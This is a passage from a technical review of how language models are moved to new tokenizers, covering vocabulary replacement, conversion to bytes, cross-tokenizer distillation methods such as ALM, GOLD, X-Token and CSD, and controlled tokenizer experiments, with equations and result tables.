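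Text prediction worsened much more. Averaged over Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B, perplexity on text in 15 languages rose from about 6 to 76. The other methods raised it further, to 120 for TokAlign, 170 for the hypernetwork and about 270,000 for FOCUS. A model can therefore answer many multiple-choice questions correctly even when it predicts ordinary text poorly.

Some of the matches are also easier than they look. Gemma and Pythia mark a space with different symbols, so *TokAlign++* counts Gemma's [ legend] as a new token and matches it to Pythia's [ legend]. The 6% overlap reported for the two vocabularies therefore understates how much they share. Other matches are looser. *TokAlign++* matches the Chinese token for "frequency" to the related [Hz], but it matches a Korean token glossed as "bold" to [ NBA]. After 1,000 training steps, with the inner layers frozen for half of them, the model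 reached the 98% mentioned earlier.

### How much the inner layers tolerate

The most informative test of frozen layers comes from a model already in use. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* describes how Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026) extended the vocabulary of an eight-billion-parameter Liquid AI model from about 65,000 to 128,000 tokens. They continued the old tokenizer's BPE merges on multilingual text, so every new token splits exactly into old ones. They copied the embeddings of 63,151 tokens and set each of the other 61,866 to the average of its pieces' embeddings.

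Training after the tokenizer swap first updated only the new tokens' vectors, on 600 billion tokens, and then the whole model, on another 400 billion. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell from 44.7% to 38.9% after the swap, then rose to 43.7% with the inner layers still frozen and to 48.3% after full training. The final gain may come from the extra training rather than the new tokenizer.

Their results by language show how the damage depends on token length. The table gives accuracy on a translated version of MMLU, where chance accuracy is 25%.

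| Language | Old tokens per new token | Original | After the swap | New vectors trained | Whole model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.03 | 56.1% | 53.5% | 55.3% | 57.2% |
| French | 1.05 | 56.5% | 53.1% | 55.6% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 1.09 | 53.9% | 46.5% | 52.2% | 54.9% |
| Korean | 1.19 | 50.7% | 41.4% | 49.8% | 52.4% |
| Arabic | 1.40 | 51.4% | 32.9% | 50.1% | 53.2% |
| Hindi | 2.38 | 32.0% | 26.2% | 33.8% | 39.6% |
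| Vietnamese | 2.59 | 35.8% | 25.6% | 38.8% | 47.4% |

In the first five languages, the drop in performance after the swap grew steadily with the length of the new tokens. Performance in Hindi and Vietnamese fell close to chance, so it could not drop much further. Training the new vectors reversed nearly all of the damage, even in Arabic, so most of it came from poor vectors rather than from layers that couldn't use longer tokens. In Hindi and Vietnamese, the frozen layers did better with the new tokens than with the old ones, though the 600 billion tokens of training may have helped.

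The copied vectors had to stay fixed in the first stage of training. When Smith and colleagues trained them along with the new ones, accuracy on a programming test fell to 1.8%, compared with 43.9% when they trained only the new ones. MMLU scores didn't change. Smith and colleagues suggest that the copied vectors drifted away from what the frozen layers could use.

These results show that inner layers can work with new tokens if the new input vectors are of a kind those layers can already use. Averaging, matching pursuit and TokAlign++ build the new vectors from old ones. The hypernetwork and the first stage of Smith and colleagues' training adjust them until the frozen layers predict well. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* goes further by training the new embeddings to reproduce the attention between tokens in the original model.

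A model trained from the start with the new tokenizer might not have learned the same layers, because its vectors and layers would develop together with nothing tying them to the old ones. For example, if [ várias] were always a single token, the early layers would never need to assemble it from pieces and might do something else instead. Replacing the vocabulary of a finished model can't show whether they would.

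### Converting a model to bytes

The most extreme change of vocabulary is to replace it with single bytes. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) converts the seven-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 in this way. A small network reads the bytes and groups them into patches, Olmo 3's inner layers process one vector per patch, and another small network writes the output as bytes.

In the first training stage, the inner layers stay frozen. The reading network learns to place patch boundaries where the old tokenizer ended its tokens, which it does with over 99% accuracy. It also learns to replace the old embeddings by minimising

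$$\lVert M_{1:4}(v)-M_{1:4}(e_{\text{old}})\rVert$$

where $v$ stands for the patch vectors, $e_{\text{old}}$ for the old embeddings of the same text, and $M_{1:4}$ for the first four inner layers. Comparing the results after four layers worked much better than comparing the vectors directly, since vectors that look alike can still have different effects on later layers.

A second stage trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens of text, as counted by the old tokenizer. Bolmo then scored lower than Olmo 3 on multiple-choice science questions (65.5% vs. 66.3%) and mathematics (48.9% vs. 55.3%). It scored much higher on tests about the characters in words (75.1% vs. 56.0%), helped by extra training data for such tasks. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues attribute most of the remaining losses to continued training in general.

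The inner layers also stayed compatible with those of Olmo 3. Adding the weight changes from an instruction-following version of Olmo 3 to Bolmo's inner layers raised Bolmo's score on following instructions from 31.1% to 67.4%, compared with 66.9% for the tuned Olmo 3 itself. But Bolmo's patches imitate the old tokens, so its inner layers still receive about one vector per old token and never have to process single bytes. Bolmo is therefore a test of reading and writing bytes only at the two ends of a model.

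Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, removed the patches as well. They cut the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B from 248,320 entries to 384: the 256 bytes and some special or reserved tokens. The old vocabulary already contained every byte, so they could copy all the vectors they needed. Even so, before further training the model scored 4.43 bits per byte on English text, compared with 0.59 for the original.

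This is compatible with the finding that models can still answer most questions when the questions are split into characters, because those models could answer in ordinary tokens. The converted model also has to predict text one byte at a time, which the original model almost never did for English words.

Training the whole model brought English down to 0.58 bits per byte within 100 steps, or roughly 55 megabytes of text, while Chinese took the full seven gigabytes. The original model processed 99.4% of Chinese characters without using byte tokens, so it had to learn nearly all of them again as three-byte sequences.

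After retraining, the byte model's scores on the MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro benchmarks were within the margin of error of the original's. When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, the byte model scored 83.4% on a Chinese exam, compared with 88.1% for the original, and 57.5% on picking characters that sound alike, compared with 96.5%. A token for a whole character can store its pronunciation in one vector, but the byte model has to recover it from the vectors of three bytes. The byte model also writes Chinese at about a quarter of the original's speed. The results show that a model can adapt quickly to bytes, but not how much its inner layers had to change, because Zhang and colleagues retrained all the weights.

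### Languages, code and numbers

Performance in other languages often declines first. When Minixhofer and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a separate tokenizer for each of five European languages, without further training, the model lost 8 to 10 points on translated MMLU questions in German, Spanish, French and Italian, where the new tokenizers used 30% to 37% fewer tokens. It lost 15 points in Russian, where the new tokenizer used 47% fewer tokens. With FOCUS instead, the model scored close to chance in all five languages.

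A new tokenizer can hurt a model's performance on code even when it splits code almost the same way as the old one. Smith and colleagues' new tokenizer used only about 3% fewer tokens for code, yet switching to it lowered the model's average score on two programming benchmarks from 30.9% to 20.8%. The model probably had more trouble writing code than reading it. Each new token is a candidate in every prediction, and averaging gives it a poor output score. Training only the new vectors raised the benchmark average to 27.9%.

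Numbers caused the sharpest failures in Goddard and Neto's tests. Mistral NeMo and Qwen2.5 split numbers into single digits, while Llama 3 groups up to three. GSM8K accuracy fell by 74% and 79% of its original value when the old and new tokenizers split numbers differently, but by only 6% when both used single digits. With single digits in both, vectors of zeros did almost as well as matching pursuit, so splitting the digits as before mattered more than the choice of method.

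Goddard and Neto suggest that the new number tokens get poor embeddings. This could explain why Mistral NeMo failed, since it needed about 1,100 of them. But the small Llama model already had a token for each of the ten digits and kept those tokens' vectors when given Qwen's tokenizer. Its GSM8K score still fell from 6.8% to 1.4%, whatever vectors the new tokens had.

A better explanation for Llama is that its inner layers learned what a single-digit token means under the old tokenizer. In Llama's training text, another digit never followed [1], because the tokenizer would have put both digits in one token. After writing [1], the model is therefore likely to end the number. Goddard and Neto found that models often gave single-digit answers to problems with multi-digit answers after the change of tokenizer, which fits this explanation.

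## Distillation between models with different tokenizers

Vocabulary replacement keeps most of a finished model. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or hidden states of another, the teacher, which is usually larger and may come from a different developer. In ordinary distillation, both models process the same text, and training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their next-token probabilities:

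$$L=\sum_i\sum_v p_T(v\mid t_{<i})\,\log\frac{p_T(v\mid t_{<i})}{p_S(v\mid t_{<i})}$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token $v$ at position $i$. The loss is zero when the two lists of probabilities are identical at every position.

The sum over $i$ needs common positions, and the sum over $v$ needs a common vocabulary. Models with different tokenizers generally have neither.

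A developer can avoid both problems by training the student on text the teacher wrote. The student then learns from one token per position instead of the teacher's full list of probabilities. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Cross-Tokenizer Knowledge Distillation with Contextual Dynamical Mapping*, tried this with Phi-3-mini as the teacher and Qwen2-0.5B as the student. The student's answers scored 24.05 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, compared with 24.07 after ordinary fine-tuning.

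Another option is to give the student the teacher's vocabulary first and then distil as usual. *TokAlign* did this with Pythia students. With Qwen2-7B as the teacher, this worked up to 4.4% better than training the student on text written by the teacher. But the student loses its own tokenizer, which the developer may want to keep.

### Sorted probabilities

Universal logit distillation (ULD), which Boizard and colleagues proposed in 2024, ignores which token each probability belongs to. It sorts both lists from highest to lowest and adds up the differences at each rank $r$:

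$$L=\sum_r\left|p_T^{(r)}-p_S^{(r)}\right|$$

Suppose the teacher gives "yes" 0.6, "no" 0.3 and "maybe" 0.1, while the student gives "no" 0.6, "yes" 0.3 and "maybe" 0.1. The ULD loss is zero, although the models prefer opposite answers. The student learns from this loss how confident to be, but it learns which answers to favor only from its normal training on the text. ULD also cuts the longer token sequence to the length of the shorter, as Le, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out in *COT2ALIGN*, so the compared predictions may belong to different places in the text.

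### Approximate likelihood matching

Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti, who also developed zero-shot tokenizer transfer, proposed approximate likelihood matching (ALM) in *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching*. ALM divides the text into chunks at shared token boundaries and compares the probability that each model gives to the whole chunk. This probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If $p_T$ and $p_S$ now stand for the two chunk probabilities, the loss for one chunk is

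$$f\big(p_T^{1/\tau},\,p_S^{1/\tau}\big)+f\big(1-p_T^{1/\tau},\,1-p_S^{1/\tau}\big)\qquad\text{with}\qquad f(p,q)=p\log\frac{p}{q}$$

Suppose that after "un" the teacher gives [believable] a probability of 0.6. The student needs three tokens, to which it gives 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, so its chunk probability is 0.36. With $\tau=1$, the loss is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.36}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.64}\approx 0.12$$

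The loss is zero when the product of the student's three token probabilities is 0.6, whatever the individual probabilities are. Without the exponent $1/\tau$, long chunks would have almost no effect. With $\tau=5$, for example, a chunk probability of 0.01 becomes 0.40.

ALM compares only two outcomes, the chunk that occurred and everything else, because there are infinitely many possible chunks. The paper's appendix proves that this gives a lower bound on the full divergence, since merging outcomes can't increase the divergence, although the main text calls it an upper bound. If both models give "believable" a probability of 0.6 after "un", the loss is zero even if the teacher puts the other 0.4 on "bearable" and the student puts it on "likely". The student can be corrected only by training on other texts in which "un" continues differently.

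The chunk probabilities can also differ even when both models are right, because a token may carry information about the next letter. Suppose " dog" followed by a space has a probability of 6%, " dog" followed by punctuation 1%, and " dogs" 3%. A model whose tokenizer has a separate [ dogs] token gives [ dog] 7%, and a model without that token gives [ dog] 10%. ALM therefore multiplies each chunk probability by the probability that the next token starts with whitespace. In the example, both models then get 6% (7% × 6/7 and 10% × 6/10).

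This correction raised the average over seven benchmarks from 54.1% to 55.5% when Minixhofer and colleagues moved a Gemma model to Qwen2's tokenizer, and from 43.2% to 45.3% when they moved a Llama model to bytes. They call it consistently beneficial, but the whole gain came from one instruction-following test, where the score rose from 46.7% to 58.0% for Gemma and from 0.2% to 16.9% for Llama. The average of the other six benchmarks fell slightly in both cases. The correction also covers only the end of each chunk, so it doesn't remove the difference in what the earlier tokens reveal.

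### Changing a tokenizer by self-distillation

In those experiments, the teacher and the student were the same model with different tokenizers. This self-distillation is another way to replace a model's vocabulary. The student starts with the teacher's inner layers and new embeddings built from the teacher's, then learns to predict text as the teacher does.

Minixhofer and colleagues trained the students on about 600 million tokens of instructions and answers. They compared ALM with ordinary fine-tuning, with MinED (the edit-distance method from *Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models*), and with DSKD, a 2024 method that translates final hidden states between the models. The table gives average accuracy on the seven benchmarks.

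| Method | Gemma-2-2B → Qwen2 tokenizer | Llama-3.2-3B → Qwen2 tokenizer | Gemma-2-2B → bytes | Llama-3.2-3B → bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.0% | 59.3% | 58.0% | 59.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 51.6% | 55.7% | 46.5% | 52.6% |
| DSKD | 51.6% | 51.1% | 47.4% | 48.7% |
| MinED | 53.0% | 57.3% | 47.1% | 52.4% |
| ALM | 55.1% | 58.6% | 50.6% | 52.0% |
| ALM and fine-tuning | 54.9% | 58.0% | 51.3% | 53.5% |

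With Qwen2's tokenizer, the Llama model kept nearly all of its average score, though its score on Chinese exam questions fell from 40.2% to 33.3%. Switching to bytes was much harder, and ALM alone did slightly worse than fine-tuning for Llama because its instruction-following score dropped from 76.6% to 49.2%.

At each byte, the byte models also added the embedding of the longest token from the old tokenizer that ended there. At the last letter of "unbelievable", for example, a byte model could receive the old embedding for [believable], so its inner layers did not have to build the word from letters alone.

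Special tokens had a surprisingly large effect. In the main experiments, each model kept its own. When Gemma adopted Qwen2's special tokens as well as its vocabulary, Gemma's average fell from 55.1% to 46.4%. Qwen2 has no beginning-of-text token, whereas Gemma had learned to direct much of its attention to one. Changing the special tokens can therefore do more damage than changing the vocabulary, even though special tokens don't affect how words are split.

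Once several models share a tokenizer, a developer can average their predictions token by token. Combining Qwen2.5-1.5B with the two converted models in this way gave an average score of 60.8%, compared with 59.3% for the best original model. Minixhofer and colleagues also used ALM to train the hypernetwork from their earlier work, which raised its average accuracy with three new tokenizers by 1.1 to 2.3 points.

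### Keeping more of the teacher's predictions

ALM uses one number per chunk, so it discards most of what the teacher predicts. GOLD, a 2025 method, keeps more by applying the KL loss to the tokens the two vocabularies share and ULD's sorted comparison to the rest.

*X-Token* (Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues, 2026) found that distillation with GOLD can be worse than training without a teacher. None of Llama 3's 1,100 tokens for two- and three-digit numbers has a match in Qwen3's vocabulary. After training with GOLD and Qwen3-4B as the teacher, Llama-3.2-1B solved 2.6% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 10.3% after the same amount of training without a teacher.

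The cause is the softmax. Let $m_T$ be the teacher's total probability on the shared tokens and $z_u$ the student's score for an unmatched token $u$. The derivative of the shared-token loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_u}=m_T\,p_S(u)$$

This is never negative, so training keeps lowering the scores of all unmatched tokens, even when a number is the right answer. The sorted comparison can't correct this because it may pair a number with any unrelated token of similar rank.

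*X-Token* replaces the split into shared and unmatched tokens with a matrix $W$ that translates student tokens into teacher tokens. An exact match gets weight 1. For any other student token, the matrix gives its first teacher piece weight 0.9, its second 0.09, and so on, keeps at most four pieces, and rescales the weights to sum to one. If the student gives [201] a probability of 0.5, about 0.45 goes to the teacher's [2]. The student's translated distribution is

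$$\tilde p_S(t)\propto\sum_s W_{st}\,p_S(s)$$

and training reduces its KL divergence from the teacher's. The later pieces [0] and [1] don't belong at this position, since the teacher is about to write [2], but their weights are small.

This raised the GSM8K score from 2.6% to 15.5%. With Phi-4-mini, which has the same multi-digit tokens as Llama, it worked less well than a variant that keeps GOLD's split and also pairs near matches, such as [Hundreds] with [Hund]. Developers therefore have to check which important tokens match before choosing a version.

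Yang and colleagues, whose chunking procedure the section on matching positions described, avoid this choice with common-support distillation (CSD). Where each model has one token in a chunk, CSD compares the probabilities of all shared tokens and adds one residual outcome for everything else. With the KL loss, the derivative for an unmatched token becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_u}=p_S(u)\left(1-\frac{r_T}{r_S}\right)$$

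where $r_T$ and $r_S$ are the two residual probabilities. Training now raises the student's unmatched scores when their total probability is too low and lowers them when it is too high. It still doesn't teach the student which unmatched token to prefer.

When a chunk is one token for one model and several for the other, CSD varies only the last of the several tokens. If the text contains "120", it compares the student's probabilities for the tokens [120] through [129] with the teacher's probabilities for the sequences [1][2][0] through [1][2][9]. The probability of each sequence is the product of its token probabilities. If both models have several tokens in the chunk, CSD compares only the probabilities of the sequence that occurred.

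CSD does not correct for boundary bias. If a teacher tokenizes numbers digit by digit, its probability for [1][2] includes the cases where the text continues to "120". Llama's probability for [12] excludes those cases, because its tokenization of "120" doesn't start with [12]. The two probabilities should therefore differ even if both models are perfect.

Each one-billion-parameter student in the main comparison trained for 30,000 steps on web text. The table gives average accuracy on five tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming.

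| Method | Qwen3-4B → Llama-3.2-1B | Phi-4-mini → Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-4B → Gemma-3-1B | Phi-4-mini → Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 30.8% | 30.8% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| ULD | 29.2% | 32.5% | 21.5% | 23.7% |
| ALM | 31.9% | 32.5% | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| GOLD | 31.0% | 35.0% | 22.2% | 21.5% |
| X-Token | 32.5% | 35.2% | 27.0% | 23.6% |
| CSD | 33.8% | 35.8% | 27.7% | 29.0% |

The Llama and Gemma students reached only 31.0% and 26.5% with larger teachers from their own families, which use the same tokenizers. The Qwen and Phi teachers are stronger models, so this doesn't mean that a different tokenizer helps. Yang and colleagues also ran ALM without its optional hidden-state loss.

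Much of CSD's lead over ALM seems to come from chunks where the tokenizers agree, since nearly all chunks for Llama and Qwen3 have one token on each side. For the uneven chunks, comparing alternatives such as [121] to [129] instead of only the observed sequence raised the Llama student's average by just 0.3 points with the Qwen teacher and 0.6 with Phi.

### Scoring text in the student's tokens

Phan, Khisti and Ullrich (2025), in *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation*, solve the tokenizer mismatch by calculating what the teacher would predict if it used the student's tokens. Their example is the unfinished sum "111+11=12". Llama 3 encodes the end as [12] and almost never predicts [2] next, because its tokenizer would have encoded the full answer as the single token [122]. A byte-level student that copied this prediction would learn to give the wrong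 answer.

The method uses the order in which BPE builds its vocabulary. The simple case is a student whose vocabulary contains only the teacher's first merges. Suppose the student has {a, b, ab} and the teacher also has [aba]. The student's sequence [a][ab] can then come from two teacher sequences, so its probability is the sum

$$P([a][ab])=P_T([a][ab])+P_T([a][aba])$$

The opposite direction requires subtraction. Suppose the teacher reads characters and the student has {a, b, ab}. The student's first token is [a] only if the text starts with "a" and the next letter isn't "b". For fair coin flips this gives

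$$P([a])=P_T(a)-P_T(ab)=\tfrac12-\tfrac14=\tfrac14$$

If the student also has [aba], the algorithm first removes that merge and then the merge for [ab]. The probability of [a][ab] is then

$$P_T(aab)-\big[P_T(aaba)-P_T(aabab)\big]=\tfrac18-\left(\tfrac1{16}-\tfrac1{32}\right)=\tfrac3{32}$$

Each merge can double the number of terms. For two arbitrary BPE vocabularies, the algorithm goes from the teacher's tokens to bytes and then up through the student's merges, so the exact calculation can take exponentially long. Phan and colleagues keep only the most likely terms, which still takes about half a second per token scored, so they scored just five candidate tokens at each position before training.

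They distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B into Gemma-2-2B on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. The student's accuracy was 52.3% before training and 47.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Combined with fine-tuning, ULD reached 48.2%, DSKD 52.8%, ALM 53.5% and the new method 55.6%. The new method's gain over the student before training is 3.3 points, much less than its 7.7-point gain over fine-tuning alone.

The simple case is also useful for saving memory. Phan and colleagues cut the vocabulary of Qwen2.5-1.5B from about 152,000 tokens to its first 32,000 merges and distilled larger Qwen models into it. The resulting model scored 63.0% on GSM8K, up from 58.1%. The same training with the full vocabulary gave 63.2%, so the improvement came from the training, and the smaller vocabulary barely reduced accuracy.

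### Using context to match tokens

Contextual dynamic mapping, the method that Chen, Liu and colleagues proposed, chooses matches for both positions and vocabulary with help from the models' predictions. For positions, it starts from edit distance and multiplies the cost of pairing two tokens by weights that rise with each model's uncertainty:

$$\text{cost}(i,j)=w_i\,w_j\times\text{edit distance}(s_i,t_j)$$

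The weighting raised the share of exactly matching spans between Phi-3 and Qwen2 from 78.3% to 82.2%. Character positions would have given the correct spans directly.

The vocabulary step is more useful. It keeps exact matches and looks for similar spellings only among each model's 100 most likely tokens at that position. This limits accidental matches such as "denoted" with "devoted", because the two words are rarely both likely at the same position. The step covered 87% of the vocabulary, compared with 65% for exact matches alone. Two methods that covered over 99% by spelling alone produced worse students.

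With Phi-3-mini teaching Qwen2-0.5B, the method averaged 25.10 ROUGE-L on five instruction-following sets, compared with 24.93 for ULD, 24.72 for MinED and 24.07 for fine-tuning. A larger Qwen2 teacher with the student's tokenizer reached 27.29. Removing the position weights lowered the score to 23.87, below fine-tuning, and removing the contextual vocabulary matches lowered it to 24.24, which eliminated most of the gain over fine-tuning.

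### Matching hidden states

ALM can add a loss that compares hidden states at the last token of each chunk:

$$L_{\text{hidden}}=\sum_{(\ell_T,\ell_S)}\sum_{\text{chunks}}\left\lVert h_T^{\ell_T}-P\,h_S^{\ell_S}\right\rVert$$

The first sum runs over chosen pairs of layers, such as the last layer of each model. The learned projection $P$ maps a student state to the teacher's width.

The effect depended on how much the tokenizer changed. In Minixhofer and colleagues' self-distillation experiments, this loss lowered the average score of Gemma with Qwen2's tokenizer from 55.5% to 55.0%, but raised that of Llama with bytes from 45.3% to 47.0%. The byte model's MMLU score rose from 52.5% to 56.5%. These runs were shorter than the ones in the self-distillation table. A byte model can evidently benefit from having states like a subword model's at the ends of tokens, though most of this model's positions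 had no target state.

DSKD, short for dual-space knowledge distillation, doesn't need fixed chunks. *DWA-KD* (2026) describes its matching as a soft correspondence between student and teacher tokens, which the model learns through attention. Tsiapali, Do and Knill (2026), in *Dual-Space Knowledge Distillation with Key-Query Matching for Large Language Models*, give the formulas. For each position, the query $Q$ is a learned projection of two student embeddings, those of the current token and the correct next token. The key $K$ contains the teacher's embeddings for its own current and next tokens. If $d_T$ is the teacher's width, the teacher states translated for the student are

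$$\tilde h=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{2d_T}}\right)V\qquad\text{with}\qquad V=P\big(h_T+e_T^{\text{next}}\big)$$

where $h_T$ is the teacher's final hidden state and $e_T^{\text{next}}$ the embedding of its correct next token (both normalised). The student's output head turns $\tilde h$ into probabilities, and the loss compares them with the student's own. A second loss translates in the other direction and compares probabilities over the teacher's vocabulary. DSKD thus translates hidden states but compares outputs.

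The translated state also contains information about the next token, because $V$ includes that token's embedding. The student's head could therefore predict the token correctly even if the teacher's hidden state were useless, so an accurate prediction from $\tilde h$ is weak evidence that the two models' final states are alike.

Tsiapali and colleagues tested whether the learned matching matters. They distilled Qwen1.5-1.8B into the smallest GPT-2 on 11,000 instructions from the Dolly collection and averaged ROUGE-L over five test sets.

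| Method | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 15.32 |
| ULD | 15.64 |
| MinED | 15.86 |
| DSKD, learned matching | 18.49 |
| DSKD, fixed chunks | 18.51 |
| DSKD, attention only within chunks | 18.08 |
| DSKD, learned matching with adversarial training | 18.81 |

Fixed chunks worked as well as learned attention. The attention mostly matched the right chunks without being given them, but it mismatched repeated tokens such as numbers. Adversarial training, which makes the student's queries harder to tell apart from the teacher's keys, added 0.3 points. DSKD scored 18.69 with GPT-2 XL as the teacher, which shares the student's tokenizer but is weaker than Qwen1.5.

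*COT2ALIGN* adds a direct comparison of hidden states to DSKD. It uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move one set of weights onto another. Each of the student's $N$ states has weight $1/N$, and each of the teacher's $M$ states has weight $1/M$. With the student's states as the rows of $X$, the teacher's as the rows of $Y$, a learned projection $P$ and the student's width $d$, the cost and the loss are

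$$C=1-\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X\,P(Y)^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad L=\sum_{i,j}T^{*}_{ij}\,C_{ij}$$

Here $T^{*}_{ij}$ is the weight that the optimal transport plan moves between student state $i$ and teacher state $j$. Le and colleagues apply this loss to the embeddings and the last layer. They also add the teacher's step-by-step reasoning to the training data.

The ablation distilled Mistral-7B into TinyLlama-1.1B. DSKD alone averaged 29.7 ROUGE-L on four datasets, and adding reasoning to the training data raised the average to 30.6. A transport loss between last-layer hidden states raised it to 31.1, and adding the embeddings raised it to 31.4. The hidden-state loss therefore added about half a point, compared with 0.9 from the new training data.

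This loss doesn't require the matched states to belong to the same text. Shuffling the teacher's states reorders the columns of $C$ and of the best plan in the same way, so the loss stays the same. A low loss means the states can be paired off distinctly, but the pairs may be wrong.

### Conflicting comparisons

Each of these papers reports the best results for its own method, and the ranking of the other methods differs between papers. DSKD scored 2.6 ROUGE-L points higher than MinED with the small GPT-2 student, but in self-distillation it did worse than MinED in three of four cases. It also did worse than fine-tuning alone when Minixhofer and colleagues distilled the mathematics model OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B into Gemma-2-2B on a large set of worked problems. The average score on two mathematics tests was 50.3% for DSKD, 51.7% for fine-tuning alone and 53.3% for ALM with fine-tuning, while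 the teacher scored 74.6%.

The ranking of ALM and ULD also varies between comparisons. For Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-1B, ALM led by 2.7 points in the 30,000-step comparison by Yang and colleagues. In a 5,000-step comparison by Sreenivas and colleagues, partly on different benchmarks, ULD led by 0.1. No method is clearly best across students, training data and training lengths, although methods that ignore the identity of important tokens carry a known risk.

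### What trained agreement can show

Distillation trains the student to match the teacher, so a match can't show that separately trained models would learn the same representation. It shows only that one set of weights can work with the student's tokenizer and still reproduce some of what the teacher computes. In self-distillation, even this is unsurprising, because the student starts with the teacher's inner layers.

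Gains from output matching alone provide no evidence about hidden states. The theorem of Marconato and colleagues doesn't apply here, because it covers only the last layer of models with a shared vocabulary and identical predictions, and these students' predictions are far from identical to their teachers'.

The hidden-state losses are more relevant to the question, but the reported results are task scores. They don't include how well the student's states match the teacher's on new text, or whether training improved the match. A better test would distil through outputs alone and then fit affine maps between student and teacher at every relative depth. A second student, trained on the same text without a teacher, would be the control and show how much the states match without distillation. If the distilled student's middle layers matched the teacher's more closely than the control's did, learning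 to make the same predictions would have brought the hidden states closer together across two tokenizers.

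## Models trained alike except for the tokenizer

Every comparison so far has mixed the effect of the tokenizer with other factors. Released models also differ in training data and architecture, and vocabulary replacement and distillation usually start from layers trained with a different tokenizer. To isolate the tokenizer's effect, a researcher has to train several models from scratch on the same data with the same design and change only the tokenizer.

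### Equal tokens or equal text

Even when two models are trained as similarly as possible apart from the tokenizer, other things have to differ. If the tokenizers split a text into different numbers of tokens, the models can train on the same number of tokens or on the same text, but not both.

The 14 models in TokSuite, by Altıntaş and colleagues, each trained on the same number of tokens, about 105 billion (100,000 batches of 256 sequences, with 4,096 tokens per sequence). Those tokens covered about 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5's byte-level tokenizer, 278 with Comma's tokenizer and 471 with Gemma-2's. The model with Gemma-2's tokenizer trained on nearly five times as much text as the byte-level model, and its context window covered more text by the same factor.

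Altıntaş and colleagues trained their models on the same number of tokens because the same amount of text would have given them different numbers of training steps, leaving some undertrained or overtrained. As a check, they trained four models on the same amount of text. The amount of text affected accuracy on ordinary questions, but it did not explain why typos and other changes to the questions reduced some models' accuracy more than others'.

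In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) trained models with 1.27 billion parameters under 46 tokenizer configurations. Published descriptions differ on what was held equal across these models. According to Schaeffer and Koyejo, the models processed the same documents in the same order, which took between 9.0 and 10.5 billion tokens depending on the tokenizer. But Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) used the same design to train 123 models with 54 tokenizers in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, and they write that they kept the number of steps roughly constant, so the amount of text may differ between models.

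Vocabulary size also changes model size, because each token needs an embedding and a row in the output head. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, calculate that this alone makes the TokSuite models range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters. Meister reduced the problem by giving the custom tokenizers vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens each.

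### Four ways to divide one vocabulary

In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) kept the vocabulary at 65,536 tokens and changed only which languages it covered. They trained 23 models on a single language each and 16 on English together with German, French, Arabic or Chinese. All 39 models had 1.09 billion parameters and 16 layers, and each trained on up to 30 billion tokens.

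Von Rad and colleagues' first tokenizer, which they call "starved", covers 419 languages, so it has few tokens for any one of them and splits German or Arabic words into many pieces. The second covers 20 languages, and the third, which they call "fair", covers only the five in the study. The last condition uses four tokenizers, one for each language pair.

To see where a bilingual model represents a sentence and its translation alike, they used a score called MEXA. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states of each sentence, weighted by position, and computed the cosine similarity $S_{ij}$ between sentence $i$ in one language and sentence $j$ in the other. For $n$ translated pairs, the score is

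$$\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big(S_{ii}>\max_{j\neq i}\{S_{ij},S_{ji}\}\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A pair counts only if each sentence is more similar to its own translation than to any other sentence in that language. Because the score compares similarities with one another, a component common to all hidden states can't raise it in the way it raises a plain cosine.

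Von Rad and colleagues measured agreement between two languages inside one model. They did not compare the hidden states of models with different tokenizers, so their results show how a tokenizer changes a model's layers, but not whether two such models end up with the same representation.

Tokenizers that covered fewer languages generally gave higher agreement, mainly in layers 0 to 8. In layers 9 to 15, agreement was already high under both the starved and the fair tokenizer, though it dropped at the last layer. The difference appeared within the first 2 to 5 billion tokens and lasted until the end of training. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that an earlier study found no such effect because it examined only the output layer.

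The table shows how far the point of high agreement moved for English and German. It also gives the effect of the second language on prediction loss, averaged over the four language pairs.

| Languages covered by the tokenizer | First layer to reach 0.90, English–German | Transfer from English to the other language | Transfer to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 419 | 13 | −0.19% | −2.76% |
| 20 | 12 | −0.69% | −3.08% |
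| 5 | 11 | −0.68% | −2.43% |
| 2 | 10 | −0.65% | −2.29% |

More vocabulary for a language did not always increase agreement. French agreement changed little between the 20- and five-language tokenizers, and Chinese agreement fell when the tokenizer went from five languages to two. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that a fairly small set of characters covers most written Chinese, so additional tokens mostly combine characters and add little.

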